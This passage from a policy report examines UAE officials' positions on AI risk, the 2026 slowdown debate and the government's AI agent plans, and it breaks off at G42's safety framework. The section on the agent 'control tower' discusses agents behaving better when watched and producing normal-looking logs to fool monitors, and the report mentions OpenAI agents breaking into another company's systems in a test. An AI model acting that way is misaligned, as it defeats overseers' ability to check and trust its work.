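In April 2024, in Washington, he returned to diplomacy, saying that leaving any country out of the global conversation would be a mistake because AI "can go sideways". He pointed out that Cold War adversaries had talked to each other about nuclear weapons. In October 2024 he said that social media had been a problem by 2007 or 2008, that governments were only now discussing solutions, and that they must not wait for AI "to get out of hand". Reports of his speeches in April 2025 do not mention catastrophe. According to Economy Middle East's *Dubai AI Week*, he wanted AI to be "frictionless" and thought that all start-ups in the UAE should put it at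 the centre of their business. By October 2026 he was promising that the UAE would not press the brakes.

He therefore warns governments that their countries will fall behind if they are slow to adopt AI, and that people may die if they are slow to regulate it. These two concerns can conflict, and he has given far more detail about how to avoid slow adoption.

### Use and trust in the UAE

The UAE has done well by the standard of early adoption. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated that 64% of the country's working-age people were using generative AI at the end of 2025, a higher share than in any other country it measured. Singapore came second with about 61%, and the United States was 24th with about 28%.

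The American figure is a problem for the first premise. The United States builds most of the world's leading models and has most of the companies that profit from them, yet it is far behind on this measure, so using AI early is evidently different from leading in AI. The ranking also cannot show that adoption makes a country richer, since rich countries with young workers and fast internet would adopt AI sooner anyway.

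Microsoft counted people who used AI products on devices it could observe, then adjusted for other devices, internet access and population. This avoids the risk that survey respondents exaggerate to please an interviewer, but the result depends on those adjustments. The count doesn't distinguish employees whose bosses insist on AI from people who are enthusiastic about it. Microsoft also sells AI, and in April 2024 it announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42.

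For *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people online in 47 countries, about 1,000 in each, between November 2024 and January 2025.

| | Microsoft | Melbourne and KPMG |
|---|---|---|
| Who | People aged 15 to 64 | Adults on online survey panels |
| How | Recorded use, with adjustments | Questionnaire |
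| What counts | Using a generative AI product | Using AI for work, study or personal reasons; willingness to trust it |
| Comparison | Singapore 61%, United States 28% | Willing to trust AI: 57% in emerging economies, 39% in advanced ones |

The study counted the UAE among the emerging economies, and trust there was well above the worldwide figure of 46%. The "97% usage" in the headline of Rasheed's article seems to be the study's figure for the UAE.

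The gap between 97% and 64% is too big to be chance, since a sample of 1,000 is normally accurate to within about three percentage points. But both figures could be right, because they are based on different definitions of use and different groups of people. Suppose an online panel can reach only 60% of adults, and that 97% of those adults use AI but only 15% of everyone else does. The national share is then 0.6 × 97% + 0.4 × 15%, or about 64%.

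Survey sampling matters more in the UAE than in most places because so many residents are foreign. A building worker who shares a room in company housing and reads mainly Bengali is much harder to recruit for an online panel than a bank manager. Researchers can adjust a sample for age and sex, but that will not replace people who never saw the questionnaire. The minister has made a similar mistake about data in general. He told Fortune that the UAE has the "least biased" datasets because 200 nationalities live there. But the country also has far more men than women and few old people, so its medical records would be a poor guide to dementia.

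Some people may also answer cautiously. A resident who could lose a job and a visa has little reason to tell a stranger that the government is using AI badly. A question about whether ChatGPT is useful is safer to answer, so high reported use is more believable than high reported trust, and both are more believable than praise for the state's safeguards. Researchers can get around this with a list experiment. They show half the sample four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one, and ask only how many each person agrees with, so nobody has to admit to agreeing with the sensitive one. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% agree with the sensitive statement.

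The Melbourne study also gives reason to doubt the second premise. In the 17 countries where the researchers could compare their results with a survey from before ChatGPT, people were using AI more but had become less trusting and more worried. The UAE was not one of the 17, so it may be an exception. Still, if ignorance were the main cause of fear, experience should have reduced it. Worldwide, 70% of people thought that AI needed regulation, and many of them must have been using it.

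Hetzner reported that Al Olama's plan for workers, which he calls the "three Rs", is to reskill people whose jobs disappear, retool those who keep theirs, and let those too old to retrain retire early. The plan is humane for citizens, but foreign workers who lose their jobs and leave the country will be missing from the next survey. Surveyed trust in AI could then rise in the UAE partly because people harmed by AI had left.

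## How Emirati officials answered warnings about AI in 2026

In July 2026, the UN secretary-general called for common safety standards for frontier AI. The head of the Red Cross warned about autonomous weapons in August, and the leaders of the largest AI companies asked for slower development in September. Emirati officials treated autonomous weapons and concentrated power as real dangers, but they rejected the idea of slowing AI down.

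### February: falling behind humanity

Al Gergawi opened the summit on 3 February by arguing that the biggest transformation in human history had happened inside people, and not in factories or laboratories, according to Gokulan, in *AI won’t just change jobs*. To show how fast things were moving, he squeezed the age of the universe into a single year, which leaves all of recorded history in the last ten seconds. (This is about right, since each second of such a year stands for some 440 years.)

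He named four forces that were changing what it means to be human: AI, advanced medicine, brain science, and digital platforms where people keep several versions of themselves. He said that AI differed from earlier tools because it thinks and learns alongside its users, and that medical diagnosis might soon depend on it entirely. He thought governments were at greater risk of falling behind humanity itself than of falling behind technology.

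A government could take the speech as a reason to reform its schools, hospitals and pensions, but would not learn from it which AI systems to be careful with. Some of the forecasts were also loose. Al Gergawi said that global life expectancy had doubled in a century and could double again in the next. Much of the first doubling came from more children surviving infancy, a gain that cannot be repeated. A second doubling would raise the average to about 146 years, while the longest life on record is 122.

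In a television interview in November 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for heavier regulation of AI and said that he did not want a handful of company leaders, himself included, to decide the technology's future (Rogelberg 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). His concern applies to Al Gergawi's thinking partner, because if doctors everywhere come to rely on one, a company will decide how it works.

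### July: "tyrannical" AI

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. Secretary-General António Guterres opened it with three warnings from the first report of a panel of forty independent experts. He said AI was spreading faster than institutions could adapt, having reached a billion people in two years, compared with 15 years for the internet. He also warned that a few companies and countries held most of the computing power, data and talent, and that AI-generated lies could now be as persuasive as the truth, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*.

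Al Olama's answer dealt mostly with the second warning. He said that technology must be accessible to "the many … not just the few", and that without deliberate governance AI could become "tyrannical", according to MITSMR Middle East's *UAE AI Minister Pushes for Guardrails to Keep AI From Becoming 'Tyrannical'*. The danger he described is a company or country owning too much AI. People who worry about loss of control use similar words for a system that nobody can stop, whoever owns it. Spreading AI more widely would help against concentrated ownership, but it could increase the risk of losing control because more people would have powerful systems.

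He also asked for stronger international institutions and an independent judiciary to oversee AI across borders. Combs (2026) reported in *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN* that he wanted access to technology and infrastructure to come first. A court is slower than the inspectors he had seemed to want in 2023, because it usually waits for someone to suffer harm and bring a case. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its authority, and neither the United States nor China accepts it for disputes in general. The request for an independent judiciary was also odd because judicial authority in the UAE ultimately rests with the rulers of its seven emirates.

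The state news agency's account of the speech, which ran as Aletihad's *Omar Sultan Al Olama participates in UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), doesn't mention tyranny or the judiciary. In it, Al Olama calls for a shift from regulation to the "governance of impact and outcomes", and from individual AI models to "integrated ecosystems" of governments, industries and society. The Arabic version in Al Bayan adds that owning the most advanced models will not be the only measure of success, and that trust in how people use AI will also matter. Al Olama was speaking on behalf of the president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, so this speech is better evidence of Abu Dhabi's position than most of his statements.

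Governing outcomes has advantages. Under this approach, a health ministry would count the cancers an AI system missed and not need to approve how it was built. The rule would still work when the technology changed, and a hospital could not excuse a bad result by producing a certificate for the software.

However, an outcome can't be measured until it happens. Guterres told the same meeting that some lines, "once crossed, cannot be uncrossed", and he asked for common baselines for frontier systems and shared ways to evaluate and verify their risks. Those would be rules about models, which Al Olama wanted the world to focus on less. Al Olama assured Guterres of the UAE's support when they met on the sidelines, but the two were asking for different things on the question that matters most for catastrophic risk.

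### September: data centres as targets

On 15 September Al Olama spoke in San Francisco at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the American software company Salesforce. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, interviewed him and brought up the war in the Gulf region. Salesforce had two backup and recovery data centres in the UAE, both through Amazon, and Benioff said that on the first day of the war "both of those data centers were destroyed". Stan (2026) reported in *UAE minister* that Salesforce's staff recovered what they could and opened a backup site outside the country. The same week, six months after the strikes, Amazon announced that it could not restore one of its UAE zones (a zone is one or more data centres run as a unit) or its whole Bahrain region.

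Al Olama told Benioff that data centres were now "more important than bridges", roads and tunnels, because people's whole lives depended on them. He said the UAE would change its requirements for data centres and stop promoting their locations.

Al Olama also set out his red lines for AI in the session. A minister's red lines do not bind companies until a law or cabinet decision adopts them. The rule change he announced concerned buildings, because an attack had already caused visible damage and nobody could call the danger speculative.

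Not publicizing locations will probably protect small sites more than large ones. The complex that OpenAI and G42 are building in Abu Dhabi is due to use about as much power as a nuclear reactor produces, and a hostile army with satellite images will find it even if the government doesn't publicize it. Backup sites far apart would help more, as Salesforce found.

Secrecy may also get in the way of oversight. Two weeks before the Geneva meeting, Guterres had launched an initiative that asks every major AI company to publish the carbon, water and land footprints of its systems. A company could give totals without revealing an address, but people living near a data centre need figures for that site. An international inspectorate would also need the address. It could accept the information in confidence, as the IAEA does for nuclear sites, so the UAE could choose to declare its data centres to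 inspectors while still hiding them from attackers.

### The September call to slow down

Three days before Al Olama appeared at Dreamforce, Amodei called for slower AI development so that people could better understand the risks of the new capabilities, Aletihad reported. Earlier that week, on 11 September, Cawley (2026) reported in *'No one is prepared for the consequences'* that OpenAI's chief scientist also wanted development to slow.

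The immediate background was a run of unsettling news. On 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" and said that AI able to help build its own successors raised serious safety questions the company had not resolved. Two days later, it announced that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (Tribe, 2026) also cited recent AI hacking incidents and the alarm raised by an employee who had resigned from Anthropic.

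The company leaders wanted international cooperation because a company that slows down alone achieves very little. Suppose the leading lab is three months ahead of its nearest rival and stops work for six months. The rival catches up halfway through and keeps going, so the next, more dangerous model arrives only three months later, and the leader has lost its position. If every lab stops for six months, the model is delayed by the full six months and the labs keep their relative positions.

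The main difficulty is getting everyone to stop, which one expert thought could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War, according to CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) described new commitments from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, but someone needs to check that competitors keep such commitments.

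President Trump, on a visit to Ireland on 13 September, dismissed the calls as "negative", Aletihad reported. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, was more constructive three weeks later, saying that the labs had to take responsibility for their risks and that the United States would propose to China a warning system for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

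Jensen Huang of Nvidia took a middle position. In Dubai in 2024, he had complained about people who scare others over AI. In 2026, he supported pacing development until the labs had confidence in their products but saw no need for new regulation, according to Times of Oman's *Jensen Huang, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei bat for AI safety and transparency* (2026).

### October: full steam ahead

The first clear Emirati answer came from Faisal Al Banai, who advises the president and has led the state research council whose institute builds the Falcon models. At the opening of an AI fair in Abu Dhabi on 6 October, he called the talk of slowing down "bla, bla" and said everyone was going full steam ahead, according to Peljto (2026), in *Al Banai na sajmu AI u Abu Dabiju*, a report for the Serbian newspaper Danas. Peljto added that Altman and Musk had backed Amodei's call, so Al Banai was dismissing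 a proposal that two of the summit's best-known guests supported.

This description of the industry was mostly fair. OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models within days of asking for a slower pace. It was not entirely true of OpenAI, which had paused work on its most capable models in September.

Al Banai's claim that everyone is racing is a weak argument against slowing down. Amodei and Altman wanted an agreement because they too thought everyone was racing. Al Banai may have meant that no agreement would ever hold, which is a more serious objection. But governments are best placed to make one hold, including the few that host very large data centres.

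Two days later, Al Olama gave an interview to the American business channel CNBC, which Al Bayan reported in Arabic. He said that the global debate had taken a dangerous and very pessimistic turn, and that governments tend to swing between too much optimism and too much pessimism. He described the UAE's position as "cautious optimism". The country recognised the risks, he said, but would not slow down or ask companies to halt progress. He thought that obstructing innovation was entirely the wrong way to deal with AI.

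Most of the people who made the September calls had asked for something milder than a halt. Huang, whose company sells the chips, suggested that a lab wait until it is confident in a product, which careful manufacturers already do. The AI minister was therefore less cautious than Huang on this question.

In 2026 the UAE became the first Arab country to ban children under 15 from social media, according to MITSMR Middle East. The government was evidently willing to restrict a popular technology once it believed the harm was real, so the disagreement over slowing AI is mainly about the evidence of harm.

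### Are AI's capabilities exaggerated?

In the same interview, Al Olama said that people greatly exaggerated what AI systems could do and how much effect they had. He accepted that there were risks but ruled out scenarios of "bleak destruction". Al Bayan presented these remarks as a reply to concerns about recent leaks and security breaches at the labs.

The first part of his statement, about what AI can do, was hard to defend when he made it because of what AI had already done. A month earlier, an AI model had solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems during an internal test.

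The UN's scientific panel had similarly warned in July that AI was advancing faster than researchers could fully understand it, according to MITSMR Middle East. Guterres said in Geneva that AI systems were already writing code and acting online with less and less human oversight.

The panel's warning is harder to discount than OpenAI's announcements, because its members serve independently of any government or company. A sceptic could reasonably doubt the announcements, since OpenAI gains from looking ahead of its rivals.

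Al Olama had a stronger case about AI's effects, which lag well behind its abilities. MITSMR Middle East reported on an analysis that found productivity gains had yet to spread beyond the technology sector. Companies and hospitals need time to change how they work before they can benefit from a more capable model. But slow economic effects are poor evidence about catastrophic risk, because someone could misuse a capable model long before most offices learn to use it well.

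Testing today's systems cannot settle whether AI will bring "bleak destruction." Al Olama and the people who want a slowdown might agree that the chatbots of 2026 are fairly safe, but they disagree about what comes later. In Al Bayan's account, the minister gave no reason for his confidence about the future.

His own government's plans are also hard to reconcile with the charge of exaggeration. In Geneva he had said that the UAE would bring agentic AI into 50% of government operations within two years, which would be reckless if people greatly overestimated what AI agents can do. He could reply that agents can process permits but are nowhere near able to destroy civilisation. That position is sensible but much narrower than the one Al Bayan reported.

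### Who answers for a "lab"

In the interview, Al Olama objected to technology companies calling themselves "labs". He said the word wrongly suggests non-profit institutions that work for the public good and have nothing to answer for, when the companies are businesses seeking revenue. He thought the debate should therefore be about holding them accountable, not about whether the technology is dangerous.

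The facts mostly support him. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and a foundation still controls it, but its main business is a for-profit company with outside shareholders. Anthropic is also a company, although its charter commits it to a public benefit, and Google DeepMind belongs to one of the most profitable companies in the world. Calling these companies "labs" also makes their product launches sound like scientific results.

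Company behaviour gives him more support. Axios quoted a member of the New York Assembly on the "long history of tech companies messaging one thing" and then paying lobbyists to do the opposite. A chief executive who calls for regulation in an interview while the company's lobbyists oppose the bill gets credit for both honesty and growth. Accountability would mean that executives face consequences when their companies' lobbying contradicts their public statements.

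Holding companies accountable also works whoever is right about the danger, though Al Olama did not spell this out. If AI is less dangerous than its makers fear, they will rarely have to pay for harm, and the rule will cost them little. If they are right, the prospect of paying gives them a reason to be careful. Their own warnings would count against them, because courts in many legal systems ask whether a company could have foreseen the harm, and that is hard to deny after its chief executive has described the danger on television.

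Guterres had made a similar case in July, saying that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account. But governments also inspect aircraft, test medicines and license reactors before anyone uses them, so his examples support advance checks as much as blame afterwards.

Blame alone runs out when the damage is larger than the company. If *p* is the chance of a disaster, *L* the harm it would do and *A* everything the company owns, then:

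*what the company expects to pay = p × (the smaller of L and A)*

Suppose a disaster has a one in 1,000 chance of happening and would cause $500 billion in harm, and the company is worth $50 billion. The expected harm to society is $500 million, but the company expects to pay only $50 million. A $100 million safeguard that removes the risk would be well worth it for everyone else, but the company would lose money on it. If a disaster killed most people, there might be no court left to award damages.

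Requiring insurance, as governments often do for nuclear operators, can close some of the gap. The insurer would then want to know how dangerous each model was before setting a premium. Al Olama wanted to put that question aside, but nobody can decide how much care a company owes without some idea of what its product could do.

MGX, the UAE's state-backed fund, has invested in OpenAI and xAI, so it would bear part of the loss if either company had to pay for a disaster. The state would also have to answer for its own Falcon models. But the UAE could start holding companies to account without waiting for a treaty. It could make incident reports and outside safety tests a condition of using the computers in its new data centres, and the American companies that want those computers would have to decide whether to accept.

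After complaining about exaggeration, Al Olama told CNBC that the UAE already had the right kind of rules. According to Al Bayan, he called them pre-emptive but not restrictive, said no other country had anything like them, and said they ensured that technology would not get out of control or spread misinformation. No set of rules anywhere ensures that, and the UAE has no dedicated AI law in force.

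Focusing on accountability also let Al Olama criticise the AI labs without contradicting the US government, whose permission the UAE needs to buy advanced chips. Bessent had made much the same point about the labs five days earlier. Al Olama may still have reached his view independently, as he has long preferred rules about how AI is used to rules about models.

### Weapons, and trust that AI has to earn

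On 14 October, six days after Al Bayan's report, Al Olama sounded much more worried. Christou reported that Al Olama had called on the major powers to agree on how to regulate AI in destructive systems, and Emirates 24/7 reported his view that AI must earn trust before it gains broader decision-making powers.

The remarks on weapons followed other warnings that summer. In Geneva, Guterres had said that international law must ban machines that select and kill people without human control. In August the UN and the head of the Red Cross warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" and asked for urgent negotiations, according to AsiaOne's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

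Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, had already raised this concern in Geneva in March 2025. He told delegates that governments used to be able to separate civilian technology from military technology and keep the military kind in the hands of states, but that nearly everything was now "dual-use" (The National, *World must ensure AI weapons do not fall into wrong hands*, 2025). The strikes on the Gulf data centres raised another problem with dual-use technology. An attacker may see a building that mostly stores sales records as a military target, particularly if an army rents space on the same computers.

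Al Olama's proposal to regulate weapons by agreement among the major powers is more modest than the ban Guterres wanted. It is also more realistic in one way, because a treaty that the largest armies ignore doesn't limit the largest arsenals. But waiting for the major powers gives each of them a veto. The convention on conventional weapons, where these talks take place, has the same weakness because it works by consensus. Most countries banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China, and the treaty still made the weapon much harder to sell and to defend in public.

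Talks on autonomous weapons resumed in Geneva on 16 November with delegates from more than 120 countries, and Guterres urged them to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026). The UAE has a stake in the result because its state-owned arms group, EDGE, makes drones and guided weapons. An Emirati delegate's support for that wording would mean more than a speech, because it would accept limits on an Emirati industry.

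The remark about trust may be the most useful idea that any Emirati official offered in 2026. Al Olama wanted oversight in proportion to risk, and accountability, before an AI system takes on bigger decisions. A ministry could apply this by having an AI agent advise an official on building permits and comparing its advice with the official's decisions. By the same arithmetic that applies to driverless taxis, about 3,000 cases in a row without a serious mistake would rule out an error rate above one in 1,000. The agent could then decide simple cases alone and start advising on harder ones.

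The record covers only one version of the system, and a developer may replace the underlying model every few months. A capable model might also behave better when it can detect that officials are checking its work. Both are reasons to keep checking a share of the cases indefinitely.

The government's two-year deadline makes this harder, because officials will be under pressure to conclude on time that the agents can be trusted. Al Olama could ease that pressure by publishing the error rate an agent must achieve before it gets more authority, and then accepting that some agents will not meet it.

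### Which dangers officials accept

| Danger | Position in 2026 | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A few companies or countries controlling AI | Accepted | Wider access; stronger international institutions |
| Attacks on data centres | Accepted | New requirements; less publicity about locations |
| Autonomous weapons | Accepted | Agreement among the major powers |
| AI gaining authority too early | Accepted | Oversight in proportion to risk |
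| Frontier AI developing too fast | Rejected | No slowdown |
| AI destroying civilisation | Ruled out | Accountability and existing rules |

Al Olama also told a conference in Dubai on 26 October that both the public and private sectors should expect economic disruption (Abigael, 2026, *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*).

In each of the cases that Emirati officials accepted, a recognisable person or institution is at fault, such as an army, a monopolist or a hasty official. They were much less willing to accept that a careful company might build something it could not control. Even the rule about earning trust covers only the powers that people give to an AI system, not those it might take for itself.

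Some of Al Olama's views have hardly changed. He described himself as cautiously optimistic in both July and October. He has argued since at least 2023 that governments should regulate the uses of AI, and he still wants countries to coordinate.

His sense of urgency has changed more. Cabral reported that in October 2023 he called the range of dangers "just so enormous to pinpoint". A year later, according to Alomar, he said governments must set boundaries or risk losing control of the technology. In both years he feared governments would act too slowly. By October 2026, when AI was far more capable and company leaders were asking for help, his concern was pessimism.

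The audience explains some of this. Diplomats in Geneva like to hear about institutions, and CNBC's viewers are mostly investors. The UAE's interests have also grown. Abigael reported that on the day Al Olama spoke about disruption, the head of G42, Peng Xiao, said the UAE could become an exporter of intelligence instead of energy. That ambition gives the country a reason to dislike talk of slowing AI development.

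The UAE may have less to lose from the September proposals than it thinks. They were aimed at the development of new frontier models, so hospitals and ministries could keep using existing models, which would still need data centres. The UAE could have supported a limit on the most powerful training runs and kept its plans for permits, schools and clinics almost unchanged.

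## What the UAE's rules and institutions do about advanced AI

In October 2026, Al Olama told CNBC that the UAE had pre-emptive rules that would keep AI under control. Since 2018 the country has created at least eight councils, posts, plans and other instruments for AI, and nearly all of them help the government use it. The only Emirati document that discusses catastrophic risk in any detail is the safety policy of G42, a company.

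### Councils, a charter and chief AI officers

The federal AI council of 2018 only proposes policies, and other bodies decide whether to adopt them. In April 2026 the prime minister renamed a more powerful body, the Ministerial Development Council, as the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a vice president of the UAE and the president's brother, chairs it. It reviews policies and legislation across the federal government, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE creates Federal Authority to lead AI, data & digital government*. It could therefore presumably send back a ministry's plan for an unsafe AI system.

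In mid-2024 the AI Office published the UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence. Its twelve principles include safety, privacy, transparency and human oversight. The charter has no penalties and does not distinguish between a frontier model and software that sorts email. Its principles could still be enforced if they were written into contracts. For example, a ministry buying an AI system could require the supplier to let staff override it, and sue if the supplier failed to do so.

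Dubai named 22 chief AI officers for its government bodies in June 2024. The UAE has also launched a training programme for chief AI officers, according to Global Government Forum's *UAE creates dedicated artificial intelligence and data authority* (2026). These officers are closer to the daily use of AI than any council, and a good one could keep a faulty system out of a hospital. But their main job is to spread AI within their own organisations, and they have no say over what developers train.

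### A federal authority with unclear powers

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, which the prime minister announced on 14 June 2026, may matter more. Al Olama chairs the authority, which reports directly to the cabinet. It takes over the UAE Data Office, his AI Office, and the digital government arm of the telecommunications regulator, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*. The Data Office had never become fully operational, as the law firm Morgan Lewis noted in *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026).

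The authority will propose laws, set standards for AI and data, and make sure federal bodies comply. The announcement does not mention compliance by private companies. The authority must also increase the digital economy's contribution to GDP, which gives it a reason to keep its standards light. *UAE establishes new federal authority for AI and data*, a note by the law firm Al Tamimi & Company, left open whether the authority would have rulemaking or enforcement powers.

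The UAE has no dedicated AI law, but other laws apply to AI. Al Tamimi & Company listed the cybercrime law, the penal code and the civil code among them. Someone who uses a chatbot to commit fraud can go to prison like any other fraudster. These laws mostly help after someone has done harm, and they do not require developers to look for dangers in advance.

The data protection law came into force on 2 January 2022, but nearly four and a half years later the government had still not issued the regulations that would settle matters such as how companies report data breaches. Morgan Lewis found that no regulator was clearly responsible for enforcing the law against private companies. If the government passed an AI law in the same way, a lab might be required to report incidents without having a regulator to report them to.

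### Using AI to write laws

The cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office in April 2025. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet*, the prime minister said the office would bring together all federal and local laws and use AI to connect them with court rulings, official procedures and public services. The system would track the laws' daily effects on people and the economy and regularly suggest changes.

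A federal white paper in January 2026 described a "unified regulatory digital twin", a live digital copy of the country's whole body of law, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In Geneva that July, Al Olama called the UAE's system the first AI-supported legislative system in the world, Al Bayan reported.

These plans do not regulate AI, but using AI to regulate could help the government do so. For example, a search of every law might show that no rule covers an AI agent that signs a contract for a ministry. A government that can use AI to draft laws quickly also should not need more than four years to write its data protection regulations.

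It also creates a new risk, because a model that misreads a legal term could repeat the mistake across hundreds of laws before anyone notices. In many countries a parliament would have a chance to catch the error, but the UAE's federal council only advises, so catching it depends largely on the officials who read the drafts.

### Half of government operations in two years

The most ambitious instrument is the 2026 plan to move 50% of the federal government's sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. Sheikh Mansour oversees it, and Al Gergawi chairs the taskforce that carries it out. (The official Arabic name for the technology means "assisting AI", which sounds tamer than "agentic".)

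The government has introduced AI agents quickly. In May it launched its first agents, which help with work such as tax audits, customer service and technical support, according to The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026). In June it gave each federal body 90 days to choose, design and start introducing its own agentic service. By late November, The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) had reported new partners, and Ata's *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (2026) had reported that nine companies would support training for government staff.

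The training programme covers 80,000 federal employees. The government wants them to produce as much as 800,000 people would, and it will link the training to promotions, appointments and performance reviews, Aletihad (2026) reported. An official who handles 20 applications in an eight-hour day has 24 minutes for each. At ten times that output, the official would have 2.4 minutes for each, which leaves little time to notice that an agent has invented a document. Many simple cases will not need a person, but the target will be hard to reconcile with the charter's principle of human oversight.

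Ministers and heads of department are directly accountable for delivering the project, according to Middle East AI News, a newsletter that uses AI to help write its articles. An official would meet the target by introducing a bad agent on time, but not by rejecting it. The newsletter also lists internal audit among the ten priority areas, so agents may soon be checking departments that also rely on agents.

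In August the taskforce issued an operating framework and a guide for 43 federal bodies. The framework sets out priorities, a timetable and governance arrangements within each body, according to *الإمارات تُطلق "نظام عمل مشروع الذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد"* (2026), from the Emirati news site 24. The guide defines generative AI, agentic AI and multi-agent systems, and gives officials criteria for classifying the systems they use. These definitions are useful because rules for agents need an agreed definition of an agent. But the three categories describe how a system works, and each could include both harmless and dangerous systems.

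Al Olama leads one of the plan's five tracks, on AI technologies and data. The track covers procedures for adopting agents, approved guidelines and systems, and secure computers to run them on. Aletihad reported that the track's members were discussing a roadmap for federal bodies in August. This may be his best chance to deal with dangerous AI inside the government, because he could keep a system off the approved list until it passed a test.

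The public evidence of success so far is mostly about adoption. At a government retreat in May, the state oil company ADNOC was the example to follow. It had more than 115 agents in areas such as finance, procurement and auditing, and its staff had built 3,000 models for their daily tasks, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects*. A ministry considering similar agents would have found a count of their mistakes more useful.

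### The agent control tower

Al Olama said at a conference in Dubai in October 2026 that the federal government had a "control tower" for its AI agents. According to the Dubai newspaper Emarat Al Youm in *عمر العلماء* (2026), it records what the agents do and how they reach decisions, and both AI systems and employees can audit these records continuously. It is meant to keep agents on their assigned course. Sky News Arabia (2026) described the announcement as the UAE's first disclosure of the system.

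If an agent handled an application for a trade licence, a system of this kind would typically log which files the agent opened, which databases it searched, what it decided and the reasons it gave. A second AI would read the log and flag anything unusual, such as a search of medical records unrelated to the application. An employee would then look at the flagged cases and a random sample of the others.

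The random sample is important because it lets employees estimate how many mistakes the monitoring AI misses. Suppose agents decide a million cases a month and make mistakes in 0.5% of them, or 5,000. If the monitoring AI catches 90% of these, 500 remain. Employees who check 1% of the unflagged cases will find only about five mistakes, but they can multiply by 100 to estimate that about 500 got through.

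Suppose the monitor runs on the same model as the agents and shares their blind spots, so it catches only half of their mistakes. The same sample would turn up about 25 mistakes, and the government would learn that its monitor was much worse than it thought. Without the sample, the government would see only that the monitor was raising fewer alarms, and might conclude that the agents were making fewer mistakes.

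A log also has limits because the reasons an AI gives for a decision are not always the real ones, and a capable agent with information about the monitor might learn to produce records that look normal. The tower would still make such deception harder and could catch many ordinary mistakes.

It is unclear which body runs the tower, though Al Olama's new authority and Al Gergawi's taskforce would both be natural choices. The government does not seem to have published the tower's rules, a list of the agents it watches or the number of errors it has found. It is also unclear whether officials can use the tower to stop an agent or only to keep logs of what agents do.

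The tower covers agents in federal services. It doesn't cover models that companies are training in Abu Dhabi data centres, so a lab could lose control of a model in the UAE without the tower recording anything. It probably also doesn't cover the agents that the Dubai and Abu Dhabi governments use.

At the same conference, Al Olama urged other countries to back their talk about autonomous weapons with clear commitments and fixed deadlines. His own government has set a deadline for adopting AI agents, and it could also set one for publishing the control tower's findings.

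### Who directs model building and investment

The Emirati decisions that matter most for frontier AI are made in Abu Dhabi. On 22 January 2024 Sheikh Mohamed, as ruler of the emirate, issued a law creating the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Law Establishing the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*. The council sets policy on AI research, infrastructure and investment, plans financing, and decides which investments take priority.

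Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser and another of the president's brothers, chairs the council. Its six original members included Peng Xiao, the head of G42, and Faisal Al Banai, who later dismissed the calls to slow AI down. Al Olama is not among the six named in Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, UAE President issues law*. The president reconstituted the council on 12 February 2025, according to Akin's *UAE President Issues Resolution Reconstituting AIATC* (2025). Hit 96.7's *UAE President issues AI council resolution* lists the nine members of the reconstituted council, and Al Olama is not among them either.

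The council's role in regulation is less clear. The 2024 announcement mentions policies and strategies but not regulation, while Akin, a law firm, included "regulating" in its description of the council's role a year later. If the council regulates AI companies, the head of the largest one helps write the rules for his own business.

The same few people run much of the industry. Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs G42 and the investment fund MGX. Al Banai has led the Abu Dhabi research council whose Technology Innovation Institute builds the Falcon models. None of these organisations reports to Al Olama, and the cabinet seems unlikely to pass a law to control them against the wishes of Abu Dhabi's ruler.

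Al Olama's part of the government also depends on G42 as a supplier. Circuit's *Abu Dhabi's Inception42 installs AI agents across UAE government* reports that Inception42, a G42 unit, is due to introduce agents across the federal government on a fixed timetable. Aletihad's *توظيف وكلاء الذكاء الاصطناعي في 50% من العمليات الحكومية* (2026) reports that G42 announced in July 2026 that the unit would work with Microsoft to speed up adoption. Al Olama has no authority over the company, but the federal government, as a large customer, could demand test results and incident reports in its contracts.

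### G42's safety framework

G42 published its Frontier AI Safety Framework in February 2025. The non-profits METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and SaferAI, which works on managing AI risk, helped write it. The framework is based on *capability thresholds*, the points at which a model's abilities become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.

G42 tests its models throughout their development for two main dangers, help with biological weapons and automated cyberattacks. The results determine how much protection a model needs against misuse and against theft. There are four levels of each:

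| Level | Protection against misuse | Protection against theft |
|---|---|---|
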